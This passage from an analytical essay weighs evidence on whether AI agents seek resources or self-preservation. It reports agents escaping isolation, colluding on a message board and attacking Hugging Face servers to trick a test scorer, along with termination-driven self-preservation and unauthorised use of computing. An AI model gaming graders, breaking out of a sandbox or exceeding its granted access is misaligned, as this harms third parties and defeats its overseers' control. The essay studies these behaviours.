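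*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) later tested newer models on a task with no fixed end. Six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. They could test each new version and declare themselves finished at any time. The model was asked to make itself better in some runs and happier in others, and in the rest it was given no goal. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in all of their runs, Opus usually within three rounds. GPT-4o did so in only one of its nine runs. When Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's other runs past the usual limit of 20 rounds, the model was still adding material at round 101.

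Whether a model stopped depended more on the model than on its instructions. The main exception was Grok-4, which tended to stop when it had no goal or was pursuing happiness, but not when it was trying to improve. The Claude models behaved more like satisficers, since they stopped even when trying to improve, a goal with no upper limit they could have reached. GPT-4o could have persisted without having an open-ended goal, because a model that is poor at noticing when its changes have stopped helping would also keep going.

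In half of the conditions in *SysAdmin*, the instructions warned the agent that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests. Claude Opus 4.6 often checked its pass rate, and when the rate was 69 per cent, the model went back to repair earlier failures. Azarm and colleagues count this as self-preservation. An agent whose goal was only to reach a threshold would also behave this way, and here the behaviour led to extra work that nobody had assigned.

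*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, a 2025 paper, describes 18 runs in which agents had tools but no assigned goal. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is evidence against the idea that models gather resources whatever they are doing. But the runs don't show how an agent with a task would behave, because resources can't help with a goal the agent doesn't have.

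### A pass mark that did not limit the means

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

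The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that an automatic scorer marked pass or fail. Once an agent had passed, it could gain nothing more from the score. But OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks. Some of those agents looked for a way to cheat and discovered that they could reach other agents, even though they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 1,200 agents eventually used a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

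These agents were like a machine that tries to prove a false conjecture. They had a satiable goal but no legitimate way to achieve it, so the limit on the score never gave them a reason to stop. The same pattern appears on a much smaller scale in *Instrumental Choices*, where agents took the shortcut about nine times as often when they had no official way to finish.

The agents ran their own programs on Hugging Face's machines, which nobody had assigned to them, and reached the internet through a cloud environment that somebody else had set up. However, they used these computers mainly to get information, and Wijk and colleagues don't describe them as collecting processors to think faster. The incident supports the claim that agents with a limited goal may take unauthorised resources, but it is weaker evidence that they seek computation in particular.

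A wish to pass their own tests also does not explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. Other agents recruited them for this, sometimes by pointing out that they had no score left to lose. But an agent that had given up on its own task would gain nothing by helping. According to the investigation, agents knew that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some ran on an internal OpenAI model that the investigators call highly persistent, so a trained habit of not giving up may also have contributed.

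Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched for these experiments took no part in the attack. Many probably never found the message board, so their absence isn't evidence of restraint. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in.

### Different goals, the same behaviour

An agent's final goal is hard to infer from such results because quite different goals can lead to the same choices, such as whether to use spare computing power that the agent comes across during a job.

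| Possible final goal | Permitted and useful for the job | Permitted but useless for the job | Forbidden, with no other way to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish this job | May take it | No reason to take it | Takes it |
| Finish this job within the rules | May take it | No reason to take it | Leaves it |
| Finish as many jobs as possible, now and later | May take it | Takes it if it would help with later jobs | Takes it unless this puts too many later jobs at risk |
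| Have as much computing power as possible | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it unless this puts too much later computing power at risk |

Agents almost never took a permitted shortcut that was useless for the job. This counts against the last goal in the table but hardly distinguishes between the others. The jobs were short and the agents had no lasting memory, so an agent that wanted to finish as many jobs as possible had little reason to save anything for later. Extra resources could still be useful for that agent's goal in other circumstances.

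An agent that shows restraint in a small test may still have large ambitions. If it expected far better opportunities later, it would be foolish to risk them for 500 cloud credits, especially if it suspected a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

Conversely, mistakes such as GPT-4o mini's runaway numbers and Gemini 2.5 Pro's unrequested work can look like signs of an open-ended goal.

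A more direct test would be to offer an agent free, permitted computing power for its own reasoning after it has met a limited target, then repeat the offer with an open-ended version of the same task. If the agent refused the computing power after making 32 paperclips but accepted it when asked to make as many as possible, that would show that the limit affected its demand for computation. But the agent would have been following its instructions both times, so its choices would not reveal its final goals, if it has any.
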